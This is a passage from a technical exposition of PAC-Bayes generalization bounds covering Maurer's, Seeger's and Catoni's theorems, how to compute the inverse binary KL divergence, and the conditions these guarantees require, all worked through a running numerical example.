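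It is a generous one, because a coin seldom hits its expected count exactly. In 10,000 flips, a coin with a bias of 2% gives exactly 200 heads with probability 0.028, and a fair coin gives exactly 5,000 with probability 0.008. Maurer uses Stirling's formula for factorials to show that each term with k between 1 and n − 1 is at most

e^(1/(12n))·√(n/(2π))·1/√(k(n−k)).

The sum of 1/√(k(n−k)) over these k approximates the integral of 1/√(t(1−t)) from 0 to 1, which is π, and never exceeds it. The terms for k = 0 and k = n contribute 1 each. The whole sum is therefore at most

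e^(1/(12n))·√(πn/2) + 2,

which is below 2√n for n ≥ 8. Direct calculation shows that the sum is at most 2√n for smaller samples as well. At n = 10,000 Seeger's estimate is 10,001, the simplified 2√n is 200, and the longer expression is about 127.

Markov's inequality completes the proof. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the order of averaging over classifiers and over samples does not matter, and the mean of Z over samples is at most 2√n. Hence Z exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. On every other sample, the earlier steps give, for all Q at once,

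n·kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ n·E[D(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ), with h drawn from Q.

Dividing by n gives **Maurer's theorem**.

If Q equals P, the divergence is zero and the complexity term is ln(2√n/δ)/n, or 0.0008 in the running example. Seeger calls such a Gibbs classifier "dumb" because it learns nothing from the data, and guarantees for it are easy to prove.

### What Maurer gained

The effect on the certificate is small when the divergence is large. These are the three versions in the running example:

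| Version | Logarithmic term, in nats | Divisor | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langford | ln(2n/δ) = 12.9 | n − 1 | 4.86% |
| Seeger | ln((n+1)/δ) = 12.2 | n | 4.85% |
| Maurer | ln(2√n/δ) = 8.3 | n | 4.79% |

In Seeger's largest experiment with the sparse method, Maurer's version would have lowered the bound from 5.02% to about 4.97%. Maurer calls the improvement "not spectacular" but finds it significant in terms of the confidence parameter. In the running example, a team could keep the certificate at 4.85% and cut the permitted probability of failure from 0.05 to 0.001.

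Maurer also extended this tighter version from 0-1 loss to any loss between 0 and 1. If a classifier has a loss of 0.3 on some example, we can replace that loss with a coin flip that gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The mean stays the same, but the result is more spread out. Since e^(n·kl(r‖R)) is a convex function of the individual losses, spreading them out can only raise its mean or leave it unchanged. Once every loss has been replaced by a coin flip, the total is binomial with mean nR, so the calculation for 0-1 loss applies and its bound of 2√n also holds for the original losses.

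Seeger's thesis already had a version for bounded losses, but its logarithmic term was ln((2n+1)/δ) and its divisor was n − 1. The thesis also generalises the theorem to predictions with more than two possible outcomes. A medical test, for example, can be correct, raise a false alarm or miss a disease. With L outcomes, Seeger bounds the KL divergence between the observed and true frequencies of all of them at once, but the ln(n+1) in the bound grows to (L − 1)·ln(n+1). Three outcomes would raise the logarithmic term in the running example from 12.2 to 21.4 nats.

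### Whether the logarithm is necessary

Maurer found the term ln(2n) in Langford's version hard to explain and asked whether it could be removed or at least reduced. Replacing it with ln(2√n) cuts it roughly in half. On removing it altogether the paper gives only a partial answer, in the form of a lower bound on the exponential moment. For 0-1 loss, true risks strictly between 0 and 1, and n ≥ 2,

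E[e^(n·D(h))] ≥ √n.

So nobody can improve the estimate 2√n by more than a factor of two. Halving it would reduce the logarithmic term in the bound by ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, and lower the certificate in the running example by about 0.01 percentage points.

That settles how large the moment is, but not whether the theorem needs the logarithm. A few very unlucky samples can make the mean of Z large, and Markov's inequality uses only that mean. Maurer considers the use of Markov's inequality the loosest step of the proof. For the posterior G, the change of measure loses nothing, so the lower bound carries over to an average over samples. This is much weaker than showing that the theorem would fail without the logarithm. Maurer concludes that removing the logarithm, if possible, would require a completely different approach.

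The logarithm is clearly unnecessary in at least one case. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the Chernoff bound gives an upper limit with ln(1/δ)/n alone. With 20 errors on 1,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, that limit is 3.3%, while Maurer's theorem gives 4.15%. The theorem is therefore a poor substitute for a test set bound when a test set is available.

Some bounds by Olivier Catoni and by Jean-Yves Audibert and Olivier Bousquet reduce or remove the dependence on ln n but multiply the divergence by a constant above 1. Maurer points out that this gives a worse bound whenever the divergence grows faster than ln n, as it usually does in machine learning. In the running example, ln(2√n) is 5.3 nats and the divergence is 100 nats, so removing the logarithm would make the bound worse if it increased the divergence term by more than 5.3%. Removing it without increasing the divergence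 term would lower the certificate only from 4.79% to 4.70%.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, because otherwise the error count of a fixed classifier would not be binomial. If 100 different examples were each copied 100 times, the copies would add no information, but the sample size in the formula would still be 10,000.

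The loss must lie between 0 and 1, or in another known range that can be rescaled to it. The comparison with coin flips fails for an unbounded loss, such as squared error with no limit on the labels. A rare but enormous loss might be absent from the sample and still dominate the true risk. Seeger notes that any guarantee for such losses needs some restriction on the data distribution.

The prior P must not depend on the n examples. The last step of the proof averages over samples for a fixed P, and if P depended on the sample, the mean of Z could be far larger than 2√n. For example, a nearest-neighbour rule trained on 10,000 examples with random labels makes no training errors but has a true risk of 0.5. If someone chose the prior after training and put all its weight on the trained rule, the divergence would be zero and the formula would give a certificate of 0.08%.

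This condition causes the most trouble in practice, because priors usually have settings that people want to tune. Seeger set aside other data for tuning, which is safe but leaves fewer examples for the bound. The alternative is to list M candidate priors in advance, use δ/M for each, and pick the best afterwards, which adds ln M to the numerator. The six trials with different kernel widths each covered 54 candidates, so this would have added 4 nats, which at n = 5,000 raises the certificate by about a tenth of a percentage point. Langford and Caruana use an infinite list of candidate variances for a Gaussian prior, with shares of δ that shrink along the list. Seeger found neither method satisfactory for a kernel with many continuous parameters.

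The bound also needs the exact empirical Gibbs risk. Gaussian process classifiers have a formula for it, but neural networks usually require drawing random weights and counting errors. Langford and Caruana therefore divide δ in half, use one half to compute an upper bound on the empirical Gibbs risk from N random evaluations, and put that upper bound into the theorem with the other half. They allow for an additional divergence of ln(2/δ′)/N, where δ′ is the half used for the simulation, so more computing time can make this term as small as one likes.

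A crude approximation to the Bayesian posterior gives a valid certificate as long as one computes r and KL(Q‖P) for the approximation itself. The certificate can still be useless. For example, Seeger mentions a sparse method whose posterior lies entirely within a set of prior probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite and the bound vacuous.

### Why a majority vote costs a factor of two

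The theorem certifies the Gibbs classifier. The limit for a majority vote is twice as high, because the vote errs only when at least half of Q's weight is on classifiers that err. The vote's error can be almost exactly twice the Gibbs risk. Suppose that classifiers with just over half of Q's weight all err on the same 9.5% of inputs, and that no classifier errs on the rest. The Gibbs risk is then about 4.8%, and the vote errs 9.5% of the time. If instead classifiers with a different 4.8% of the weight err on each input, the Gibbs risk is still 4.8%, but the vote never errs. Because the Gibbs risk is the same in both cases, a bound that uses nothing else has to allow for the worse one.

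For Gaussian process classifiers, the sign of the mean score gives the same prediction as the vote, because the distribution of scores at each input is symmetric about its mean. The factor of two therefore applies to this averaged classifier as well. The averaged classifier takes less computation to run than the Gibbs classifier, since it needs only the mean of each score and not the variance, and it did better in all of Seeger's experiments. With the sparse method and 9,000 examples, its test error was 0.42%, against 1.16% for the Gibbs classifier, but its guarantee was 10.0%, against 5.0%. The doubled guarantee was still well below the 30% from the compression bound, which applies to the averaged classifier directly.

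Seeger called this reversal a dilemma because hardly anyone uses the classifier with the better guarantee. He left open the problem of finding a bound for averaged classifiers at least as good as the one for Gibbs classifiers. One approach uses the margin, which measures how decisively a weighted combination favours the correct label. In *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, Langford and Shawe-Taylor show that a weighted combination with large margins has a randomised counterpart with negligibly higher training error. They use this to derive a bound for the original classifier that depends on the distribution of its margins.

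## The inverse as a supremum: when it is attained and how it is computed

Maurer's theorem limits kl(r‖R), and the certificate is the largest true risk that this limit allows. Stated formally, for an empirical risk r in [0,1] and a complexity term ε ≥ 0, the upper inverse is

kl⁻¹(r, ε) = sup{q in [0,1] : kl(r‖q) ≤ ε}.

The supremum of a set is the smallest number that no member exceeds. Whenever the theorem's inequality holds, R is a member of the set, so R ≤ kl⁻¹(r, ε) by definition. The certificate is therefore valid whether or not the supremum belongs to the set. Membership matters for computation, because if the set has a largest member q and kl(r‖q) = ε, a computer can find the certificate by solving that equation for q.

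In the running example, the allowed set runs from 0.57% to 4.79%, and kl(0.02‖q) = 0.01083 at both ends. The equation therefore has two solutions, one on each side of r, so "the inverse" would be ambiguous without the word "upper". *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* includes a lemma that resolves this ambiguity by making the inverse a function rather than a set-valued map. Reeb, Doerr and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* that the theorem also gives a lower bound on the true risk that holds simultaneously. So with the same 95% probability, the classifier in the example errs at least 0.57% of the time.

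### Risk or gap

Seeger defined the inverse differently in 2002. His function returns the gap between the two risks, the t ≥ 0 for which kl(r‖r+t) = ε, and his theorem then adds r. Maurer takes the supremum over the risk itself. In the running example, Seeger's function gives 0.0279 and Maurer's gives 0.0479. Using 0.0279 as the certificate would claim a true risk of at most 2.8%, which the theorem does not support. Adding r to 0.0479 would give 6.8%, which is valid but needlessly loose.

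García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, remark that the gap version is not really the inverse of a function, though it makes their proofs simpler. The gap also rises and then falls as r increases, while the risk version only rises. With ε fixed at 0.01083, the gap is 1.1 percentage points at r = 0, 2.8 at r = 0.02, 7.3 at r = 0.50 and zero at r = 1.

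Seeger's theorem relies on the fact that t is at most the gap inverse exactly when kl(r‖r+t) ≤ ε. His paper has the second inequality the wrong way round, but the bound derived from it is correct.

### Why the set has a largest member

Take r strictly between 0 and 1 and a finite ε. For q between 0 and 1, the derivative of the binary KL in its second argument is

(1−r)/(1−q) − r/q = (q−r)/(q(1−q)).

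The derivative of kl(r‖q) with respect to q is positive for q above r, so the divergence rises continuously and strictly from zero as q moves up from r. It grows without limit as q approaches 1 because of the term (1−r) ln((1−r)/(1−q)). Therefore, however large ε is, exactly one q in [r,1) satisfies kl(r‖q) = ε. This q is the largest allowed value, since the divergence exceeds ε at every larger value, so the supremum is a maximum.

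The derivative is negative below r, so the same argument gives a single lower solution. The allowed set is the closed interval between the two solutions, which contains r because kl(r‖r) = 0.

At r = 0 the binary KL reduces to −ln(1−q), which still rises from zero to infinity as q goes from 0 to 1. The argument for the upper end therefore also applies here, and the equation has an explicit solution, q = 1 − e^(−ε).

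At the other extreme, r = 1, the divergence is kl(1‖q) = −ln q, which falls to zero as q rises to 1. The allowed set is [e^(−ε), 1], so the supremum is 1, where the constraint is slack because the divergence is 0 rather than ε. A certificate of 1 is acceptable for a classifier that was wrong on every example, but a program that searches for a solution of kl(1‖q) = ε in [r, 1] will not find one. In their main text, Reeb and colleagues describe the maximum as the unique solution in that interval, which is true only for r below 1. In their appendix, they set the value to 1 separately for r = 1 and for infinite ε.

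| Case | Allowed set | kl⁻¹(r, ε) | Divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < r < 1, 0 < ε < ∞ | closed interval with r inside | the solution above r | ε |
| r = 0, 0 < ε < ∞ | [0, 1−e^(−ε)] | 1−e^(−ε) | ε |
| r = 1, 0 < ε < ∞ | [e^(−ε), 1] | 1 | 0 |
| ε = 0 | r alone | r | 0 |
| ε = ∞ | [0, 1] | 1 | ∞ if r < 1, 0 if r = 1 |

In Maurer's theorem, ε is never 0, because the complexity term is at least ln(2√n/δ)/n even when the posterior equals the prior. However, ε is infinite when the posterior gives positive probability to a classifier whose prior probability is zero.

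### Small changes to the definition

Some authors restrict the candidates to q ≥ r, which doesn't change the supremum because r is always in the set. García-Pérez and colleagues use the half-open range [r,1), which gives the same value for r below 1 and finite ε, since q = 1 has infinite divergence. But at r = 1 the range [1,1) is empty, and the usual convention gives an empty subset of [0,1] the supremum 0, which would certify a classifier that is always wrong as perfect. Their paper assumes risks strictly between 0 and 1, so this case does not arise. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) uses the closed range [r,1], which works for every r.

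Another variant replaces kl(r‖q) ≤ ε with kl(r‖q) < ε. For positive ε the supremum stays the same, so the computed certificate does not change. If r < 1, however, the set no longer contains its supremum, so the supremum is not a maximum. At r = 1 it is still a maximum, because q = 1 has zero divergence. With ε = 0 the set is empty. The proof of Maurer's theorem gives the strict inequality with the same probability, because Markov's inequality also covers the event that Z equals its threshold. So for r < 1 and a finite divergence, the true risk is strictly less than the certificate with probability at least 1 − δ.

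For a loss between a and b instead of 0 and 1, Lemire Paquin and colleagues rescale the empirical risk, invert, and scale back:

a + (b−a)·kl⁻¹((r−a)/(b−a), ε).

A loss between 0 and 4 with an average of 0.08 has a rescaled risk of 0.02, so with the running example's ε its certificate is 4 × 0.0479, or about 0.19.

### The order of the arguments

The empirical risk r must be the first argument of kl. With the arguments swapped, the definition would be sup{q : kl(q‖r) ≤ ε}. At r = 0, kl(q‖0) is infinite for every positive q, so the supremum would be 0 and the formula would certify a true risk of exactly zero.

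Suppose that a classifier, fixed in advance, errs once in 10,000 examples on average. It makes no errors on a sample of 10,000 with probability 0.37. For every such sample, the swapped formula would put the classifier's true error at zero, so the formula would fail at least 37% of the time when the user had asked for a failure rate of 5%.

For other values of r the mistake is harder to notice. When r + q is below 1 and q is above r, kl(q‖r) is larger than kl(r‖q), so the swapped inequality rules out values of q that the theorem allows. This is why swapping the arguments in the running example gave 4.4%, which looks plausible.

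Alquier makes this slip in print. He states Maurer's theorem with the empirical risk as the first argument of kl, but then defines kl⁻¹(q|b) as the supremum of p with kl(p|q) ≤ b and substitutes the empirical risk for q, which makes it the second argument. He credits the definition to Seeger, whose own has the right order. The swap is almost certainly a misprint, because Alquier goes on to explain that the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n when there are no empirical errors, and the printed definition would make it zero for every n. Code based on his formula should use kl(q|p) instead.

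### The inverse increases in both arguments

The supremum cannot decrease as ε grows, because a larger ε allows every candidate that a smaller one did. When r is below 1, the supremum strictly increases, because the solution of kl(r‖q) = ε increases with ε.

For r, take two empirical risks r₁ < r₂ and let q₁ = kl⁻¹(r₁, ε), with ε finite. If q₁ is no higher than r₂, there is little to prove, since the inverse at r₂ is at least r₂. If q₁ is above r₂, look at the derivative of the binary KL in its first argument,

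ln(r/q) − ln((1−r)/(1−q)),

which is negative for r below q. Moving the empirical risk from r₁ up to r₂ brings it closer to q₁ and lowers the divergence, so kl(r₂‖q₁) < kl(r₁‖q₁) = ε. The candidate q₁ is therefore allowed at r₂ as well, with room to spare, and the inverse at r₂ is higher.

Because of this property, anyone who lacks the exact value of r or of the divergence can put in an upper bound instead and still have a valid certificate. Neural networks need this for r. García-Pérez and colleagues, for instance, estimate the empirical Gibbs risk from 150,000 networks drawn from the posterior. Suppose such a simulation gave exactly 2% in the running example, and split δ = 0.05 into 0.01 for the simulation and 0.04 for the theorem. The bound that Langford and Caruana used for the simulation gives an upper limit on r of

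kl⁻¹(0.02, ln(2/0.01)/150,000) = 2.12%.

With δ = 0.04, the complexity term is 0.01085, and a second inversion, kl⁻¹(0.0212, 0.01085), gives 4.97%. Not knowing r exactly raises the bound by about 0.18 percentage points.

Monotonicity in ε gives another way to choose among several priors. Reeb and colleagues combine a countable list of candidate priors P₁, P₂, … into one mixture P with weights w₁, w₂, …. The mixture's density at any point is at least wⱼ times that of Pⱼ, and so

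KL(Q‖P) ≤ KL(Q‖Pⱼ) + ln(1/wⱼ).

Since the inverse increases in ε, we can replace the left-hand side with the right-hand side. With M equal weights, this adds ln M, the same amount as the union bound over M priors.

The penalty is small in their application. They fit a Gaussian process whose kernel has two continuous parameters, tune both freely, and then round the logarithm of each to two decimals between −6 and 6. This gives 1,201 possible values per parameter, so the penalty is 2 ln 1201, or 14.2 nats. They found that the rounding had virtually no effect on the predictions. In the running example, an extra 14.2 nats would raise the certificate from 4.79% to 5.02%. However, the penalty grows with the number of parameters, and it would be 716 nats for a kernel with a separate length scale for each of 100 inputs.

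### Bisection

No closed formula for the inverse is known when r lies strictly between 0 and 1, but the proof that the supremum is attained also gives a way to compute it. The divergence keeps increasing above r, so evaluating it at any point there shows whether the certificate is higher or lower than that point. Bisection uses this to halve the interval containing the certificate with each evaluation.

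```
function upper_inverse(r, eps, tol):
    if r = 1 or eps = infinity: return 1
    if r = 0: return 1 - exp(-eps)
    lo = r
    hi = 1
    while hi - lo > tol:
        mid = (lo + hi) / 2
        if kl(r, mid) <= eps:
            lo = mid
        else:
            hi = mid
    return hi
```

The certificate stays between lo and hi. The last line returns hi because a slightly high answer is still a valid bound, while lo might be slightly below the value the theorem supports. For the same reason, a printed certificate should be rounded up.

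In the running example r is 0.02 and ε, to more digits than before, is 0.0108294. The first ten steps are:

| Step | q tried | kl(0.02‖q) | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5100 | 0.6145 | 0.0200 to 0.5100 |
| 2 | 0.2650 | 0.2302 | 0.0200 to 0.2650 |
| 3 | 0.1425 | 0.0916 | 0.0200 to 0.1425 |
| 4 | 0.0813 | 0.0352 | 0.0200 to 0.0813 |
| 5 | 0.0506 | 0.0125 | 0.0200 to 0.0506 |
| 6 | 0.0353 | 0.0041 | 0.0353 to 0.0506 |
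| 7 | 0.0430 | 0.0079 | 0.0430 to 0.0506 |
| 8 | 0.0468 | 0.0102 | 0.0468 to 0.0506 |
| 9 | 0.0487 | 0.0113 | 0.0468 to 0.0487 |
| 10 | 0.0478 | 0.0107 | 0.0478 to 0.0487 |

After 20 steps the interval is less than one millionth wide, and the certificate is 4.79%. Pinsker's inequality implies that the inverse is at most r + √(ε/2), here 0.0936, so starting from that value instead of 1 saves three of the 20 steps.

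### Newton's method

Seeger recommends Newton's method, which follows the tangent of the curve instead of halving an interval. Each step replaces q with

q − (kl(r‖q) − ε)·q(1−q)/(q−r).

It works well here because kl(r‖q) is convex in q. The tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve. If q is above the certificate, the tangent therefore reaches the level ε at a point that is still no lower than the certificate. The iterates come down towards the answer without passing it, so each one is a valid bound and the user can stop at any time. From Pinsker's limit, the running example takes four steps:

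| Step | q | kl(0.02‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.09358 | 0.04563 |
| 1 | 0.05347 | 0.01438 |
| 2 | 0.04809 | 0.01095 |
| 3 | 0.047888 | 0.010830 |
| 4 | 0.047887 | 0.010829 |

Starting Newton's method below the certificate is risky. At q = r the curve is flat, so the step divides by zero. Just above r the tangent is so shallow that the first step can land outside the range 0 to 1. From q = 0.0201, for example, it lands at about 2.15. If Pinsker's limit is 1 or more, a few bisection steps will supply a safe start. Either method inverts one bound in no noticeable time, so bisection is the sensible default, and Newton's method is worth the trouble mainly when a program needs many inversions.

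### How fast the certificate changes

Training a classifier to minimize its certificate directly by gradient descent requires the derivatives of kl⁻¹, but not a formula for kl⁻¹ itself. Let q = kl⁻¹(r, ε), with r strictly between 0 and 1 and ε positive and finite. Then kl(r‖q) = ε holds for all nearby values of r and ε, so one can differentiate both sides.

Changing ε alone gives (q−r)/(q(1−q)) · ∂q/∂ε = 1, so

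∂q/∂ε = q(1−q)/(q−r).

Changing r alone leaves the right-hand side fixed, so the direct effect of r on the divergence and its indirect effect through q must cancel. This gives

∂q/∂r = [ln((1−r)/(1−q)) − ln(r/q)] · q(1−q)/(q−r).

These are the formulas of Reeb and colleagues in a slightly simpler form. A program first finds q by bisection or Newton's method and then substitutes it, with no need to differentiate through the search. For any parameter θ of the posterior, the chain rule combines them:

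dq/dθ = ∂q/∂r · dr/dθ + ∂q/∂ε · dε/dθ.

In the running example, ∂q/∂ε is 1.63 and ∂q/∂r is 1.47. One extra nat of divergence raises ε by 0.0001 and the certificate by 0.016 percentage points. One extra training error, on average over the posterior, raises r by 0.0001 and the certificate by 0.015 points. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the certificate by less than 0.03 points.

The ratio of the two derivatives works as an exchange rate between errors and nats. It equals

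ln(q(1−r)/(r(1−q))),

or 0.90 here, so a small change in training that removes one error on average lowers the certificate only if it adds less than 0.90 nats. The same logarithm gave the best λ in the proof of the Chernoff bound, and it is also the value of c that attains the second supremum, over the Catoni parameter, in Catoni's approach.

Reeb and colleagues derived the formulas to train Gaussian processes on the certificate itself. They believed nobody had used the bound for learning in this form before, and suspected this was because the derivatives had looked too difficult. García-Pérez and colleagues, who use the same gradient to train neural networks, trace the technique to a 2009 paper on linear classifiers by Pascal Germain and colleagues, which later work seems to have overlooked. The main text of García-Pérez and colleagues' paper has the gradient right, but the last line of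 the derivation in its appendix has the wrong sign on the complexity term, so a program built on that line would reward divergence from the prior instead of penalising it.

### No errors on the sample

If the classifier in the running example had made no errors, with everything else unchanged, the certificate would need no search:

kl⁻¹(0, 0.0108294) = 1 − e^(−0.0108294) = 0.01077,

or about 1.08%. This is slightly less than ε itself, since 1 − e^(−ε) is never more than ε. Pinsker's limit at the same point is √(ε/2), or 7.4%.

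The derivative in r becomes infinite as r falls to zero, because of the term −ln(r/q), so the first few errors raise the certificate the most. Going from no errors to an average of one in 10,000 raises it by 0.057 percentage points, from 1.077% to 1.134%. This is nearly four times the increase from one more error at r = 0.02. A gradient-based training method should therefore keep r slightly above zero in the formula or treat r = 0 separately.

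The same equation also gives the number of examples needed to bring the certificate down to twice the empirical risk. For small r, kl(r‖2r) is approximately (1 − ln 2)·r, or 0.31r. The complexity term has to fall to that level, so the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to 1/r. At r = 0.02 the exact divergence is 0.00634. If KL(Q‖P) stayed at 100 nats, the running example would need about 17,100 examples instead of 10,000 for a certificate of 4%.

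*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes this calculation for language models that use a variable amount of computation on each question. When the user picks one of four procedures, certifying a 2% error rate to within a factor of two takes 4,076 examples. With 96 examples and an empirical risk of 2.1%, the certificate is 21.9%. On a set of school mathematics problems with an error rate of about 4%, the certificate falls from 19.3% after 96 problems to 10.9% after 659, which is still more than twice the error rate. Exact inversion gives the tightest bound the inequality allows, but that bound is still loose when the sample is small.

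## 2007 to 2024: Catoni's bound and its relation to the inverse

The Seeger bound limits the binary KL, so a user has to invert it numerically to get a certificate. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, proved a bound that gives the certificate as an explicit formula. For any number c > 0 chosen before the sample arrives, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

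R ≤ [1 − exp(−c·r − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − exp(−c)).

Catoni writes λ for cn and calls it an inverse temperature, because the same mathematics describes particle systems in statistical mechanics. The fraction inside the exponential, written ε₀ here, is Maurer's complexity term ε without the ln(2√n). In the running example, ε₀ is 0.01030 and ε is 0.01083.

In the running example, Catoni's bound gives a certificate of 6.2% with c = 0.3, 4.70% with c = 0.88 and 5.7% with c = 2. The Seeger bound gives 4.79%. So Catoni's bound can be better or worse than Seeger's, depending on c, which the user must choose before seeing the data.

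### One theorem behind both bounds

Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, proved a theorem that yields both results. It replaces the binary KL with any convex function φ of the two risks. With probability at least 1 − δ, all posteriors satisfy

φ(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(M/δ))/n,

where M is the supremum, over true risks R between 0 and 1, of

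Σₖ C(n,k)·R^k·(1−R)^(n−k)·e^(n·φ(k/n, R)), for k from 0 to n.

This sum is the mean of e^(n·φ) over samples, for one classifier with true risk R. The original theorem averages it over classifiers drawn from the prior. Bégin, Germain and colleagues (2016) introduced the supremum in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence* because the true risks are unknown. The other steps are those of Seeger's proof, which uses no property of the binary KL except convexity until it calculates the moment.

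When φ = kl, R cancels from every term of the sum. Then M is at most 2√n, and the result is Maurer's theorem.

To get Catoni's bound, Germain and colleagues look for a function that is linear in the empirical risk, φ(r, q) = F(q) − c·r, with F still to be chosen. The moment of such a function is

e^(n·F(R)) · Σₖ C(n,k)·R^k·(1−R)^(n−k)·e^(−ck) = [e^(F(R)) · (1 − R + R·e^(−c))]ⁿ.

The second factor in the brackets is the moment from the proof of the Chernoff bound, with c in the role of λ. Choosing F(q) = −ln(1 − q(1−e^(−c))) makes the brackets equal 1 for every R. The function is then

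φ_c(r, q) = −c·r − ln(1 − q(1−e^(−c))),

which is convex because minus the logarithm of a linear function is convex. Its M is 1, so ln M is zero and the theorem reduces to φ_c(r, R) ≤ ε₀. Moving c·r to the other side and exponentiating gives

1 − R(1−e^(−c)) ≥ exp(−c·r − ε₀),

and solving for R gives Catoni's formula. For losses between 0 and 1 that are not simply right or wrong, Hoeffding's comparison with a coin flip shows that the moment is at most 1, so the bound still holds.

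Catoni's own derivation only requires the examples to be independent. They may come from different distributions, in which case R is the classifier's error probability averaged over those n distributions. Catoni's earlier drafts used a Bernstein approximation to the moment of a coin flip, but he found that keeping the exact moment gave simpler and tighter results.

### The binary KL as the upper edge of Catoni's family

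Now hold r and q fixed and let c vary. The functions φ_c never rise above the binary KL, and together they reach it:

kl(r‖q) = sup over real c of {−c·r − ln(1 − q(1−e^(−c)))}.

The expression in braces is −f(c), where f is the function minimised in the proof of the Chernoff bound, with q in place of R. The same calculation, with negative c allowed, shows that for r and q strictly between 0 and 1 the supremum is attained at

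c = ln[q(1−r)/(r(1−q))].

This c is positive when q is above r, so for an upper bound on the risk only positive values matter.

When r = 0, the expression becomes −ln(1 − q(1−e^(−c))). For 0 < q < 1, this rises with c towards −ln(1−q), which equals kl(0‖q), but no finite c reaches that limit. Germain and colleagues state the identity as a maximum over c ≥ 0 for all 0 ≤ r ≤ q < 1, but it should be a supremum when r = 0 and q > 0.

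The identity ties Catoni's formula to the upper inverse. Take any complexity level ε and a candidate risk q no lower than r. Then kl(r‖q) ≤ ε holds if and only if φ_c(r, q) ≤ ε for every c > 0. Solved for q, each of those inequalities puts q at or below Catoni's expression with that value of c. The candidates that survive all of them are therefore those up to the infimum, and

kl⁻¹(r, ε) = inf over c > 0 of [1 − exp(−c·r − ε)]/(1 − exp(−c)).

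The minimum of Catoni's expression over c equals the upper inverse when both use the same complexity term. In the running example, kl⁻¹(0.02, ε₀) is 4.70%, and the minimising c is ln(0.0470·0.98/(0.02·0.953)), or 0.88. Seeger's bound is higher, at 4.79%, entirely because of its ln(2√n) term.

It is natural to wonder whether some cleverer convex function could do better than 4.70%. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* proves that none can, for given values of r and KL(Q‖P). A short argument uses the change of measure again, this time on error counts. Compare n flips of a coin with bias q to n flips of a coin with bias r. The divergence between the two counts is n·kl(r‖q), so

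ln M ≥ n·E[φ(K/n, q)] − n·kl(r‖q) ≥ n·φ(r, q) − n·kl(r‖q),

where K is the count for the coin with bias r and the last step is Jensen's inequality. Dividing by n gives φ(r, q) − (ln M)/n ≤ kl(r‖q). Whatever the function φ, then, its bound allows every candidate with kl(r‖q) ≤ ε₀, and the certificate cannot be below kl⁻¹(r, ε₀).

### What it costs to choose c

Catoni's bound has no ln(2√n), but its guarantee holds for one c at a time. Any c between about 0.68 and 1.14 beats the Seeger bound in the running example, so a user who can predict roughly how training will go does well. Catoni gives an approximate formula for the best value,

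c ≈ √(2ε₀/(r(1−r))),

which comes to 1.03 here and would give 4.73%. But r and the divergence are only known after training. Somebody who expected an empirical risk of 1% and a divergence of 200 nats would have set c to about 2, and would be left with 5.7%.

Catoni's theorem does not cover choosing c after seeing the data to get the lowest bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* calls this "illegal". The problem is the same as with picking the best of many classifiers. The bounds for different c fail on different samples, and the lowest bound fails whenever any of them does. The theorem does not guarantee that the probability of at least one failure stays below δ.

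Minimising the bound over c after seeing the sample is valid if the classifier is fixed in advance. There is then a critical value of c for which, if the bound holds, it holds for every other c too. This value depends only on n, δ and the classifier's true risk, which is unknown but not random. The bound at the critical c fails with probability at most δ, so the user can minimise over c without knowing the critical value. Catoni gives an example with 200 errors in 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, where the minimum is 24.02% at c = 0.234. The minimised bound is the Chernoff limit from the 1950s in another form. The argument fails for a posterior that depends on the data, because the critical c then depends on R(Q) and KL(Q‖P), which change from sample to sample.

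The Seeger bound contains the term ln(2√n) because its proof lets c depend on the data. For a fixed classifier h and a fixed c, e^(n·φ_c(r(h), R(h))) has mean 1 over samples. If we instead maximize over c before taking the mean, the variational formula turns this quantity into e^(n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))). Maurer showed that its mean lies between √n and 2√n when the true risk is strictly between 0 and 1. A later section returns to whether a different proof could avoid the ln(2√n) term.

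Another method is to list several values of c beforehand and divide δ among them. Catoni uses the infinite grid λ = α^k for k = 0, 1, 2, …, with α > 1, and gives the k-th value the share δ/((k+1)(k+2)), so that the shares add up to δ. With α = 2, the most useful grid point in the running example is λ = 2¹³ = 8,192, or c = 0.82. Its share is δ/210, which adds ln 210 to the complexity. A shorter list adds less, but it requires specifying in advance where c might lie.

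| How c is chosen | Added to ln(1/δ), in nats | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| fixed at 0.3 | 0 | 6.2% |
| fixed at 0.88 | 0 | 4.70% |
| fixed at 2 | 0 | 5.7% |
| best of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 | ln 5 = 1.6 | 4.75% |
| Catoni's grid with α = 2 | ln 210 = 5.3 | 4.80% |
| Seeger bound, no choice needed | ln(2√n) = 5.3 | 4.79% |

The five-value list gives a tighter bound than Seeger's here, and a barely tighter one at empirical risks of 0 and 0.50. But a gain of 0.04 percentage points matters little, and the Seeger bound doesn't require the user to justify a list.

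Catoni's bound with a fixed c compares less well with the Seeger bound than its best case suggests, because the same c must be used for every sample. Suppose that half of all samples led to an empirical risk of 0.02 and the other half to zero, always with a divergence of 100 nats. The Seeger certificates would average 2.93%, while Catoni's would average 3.15% with the best single c, about 1.2.

For a posterior with no errors on the sample, Catoni does get something for nothing. The formula then decreases as c grows, so every sample on which the bound fails at one c is also a failure at any larger c. The probability of failure stays at or below δ throughout, and the limit is valid too: with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior with r = 0 satisfies

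R ≤ 1 − exp(−ε₀).

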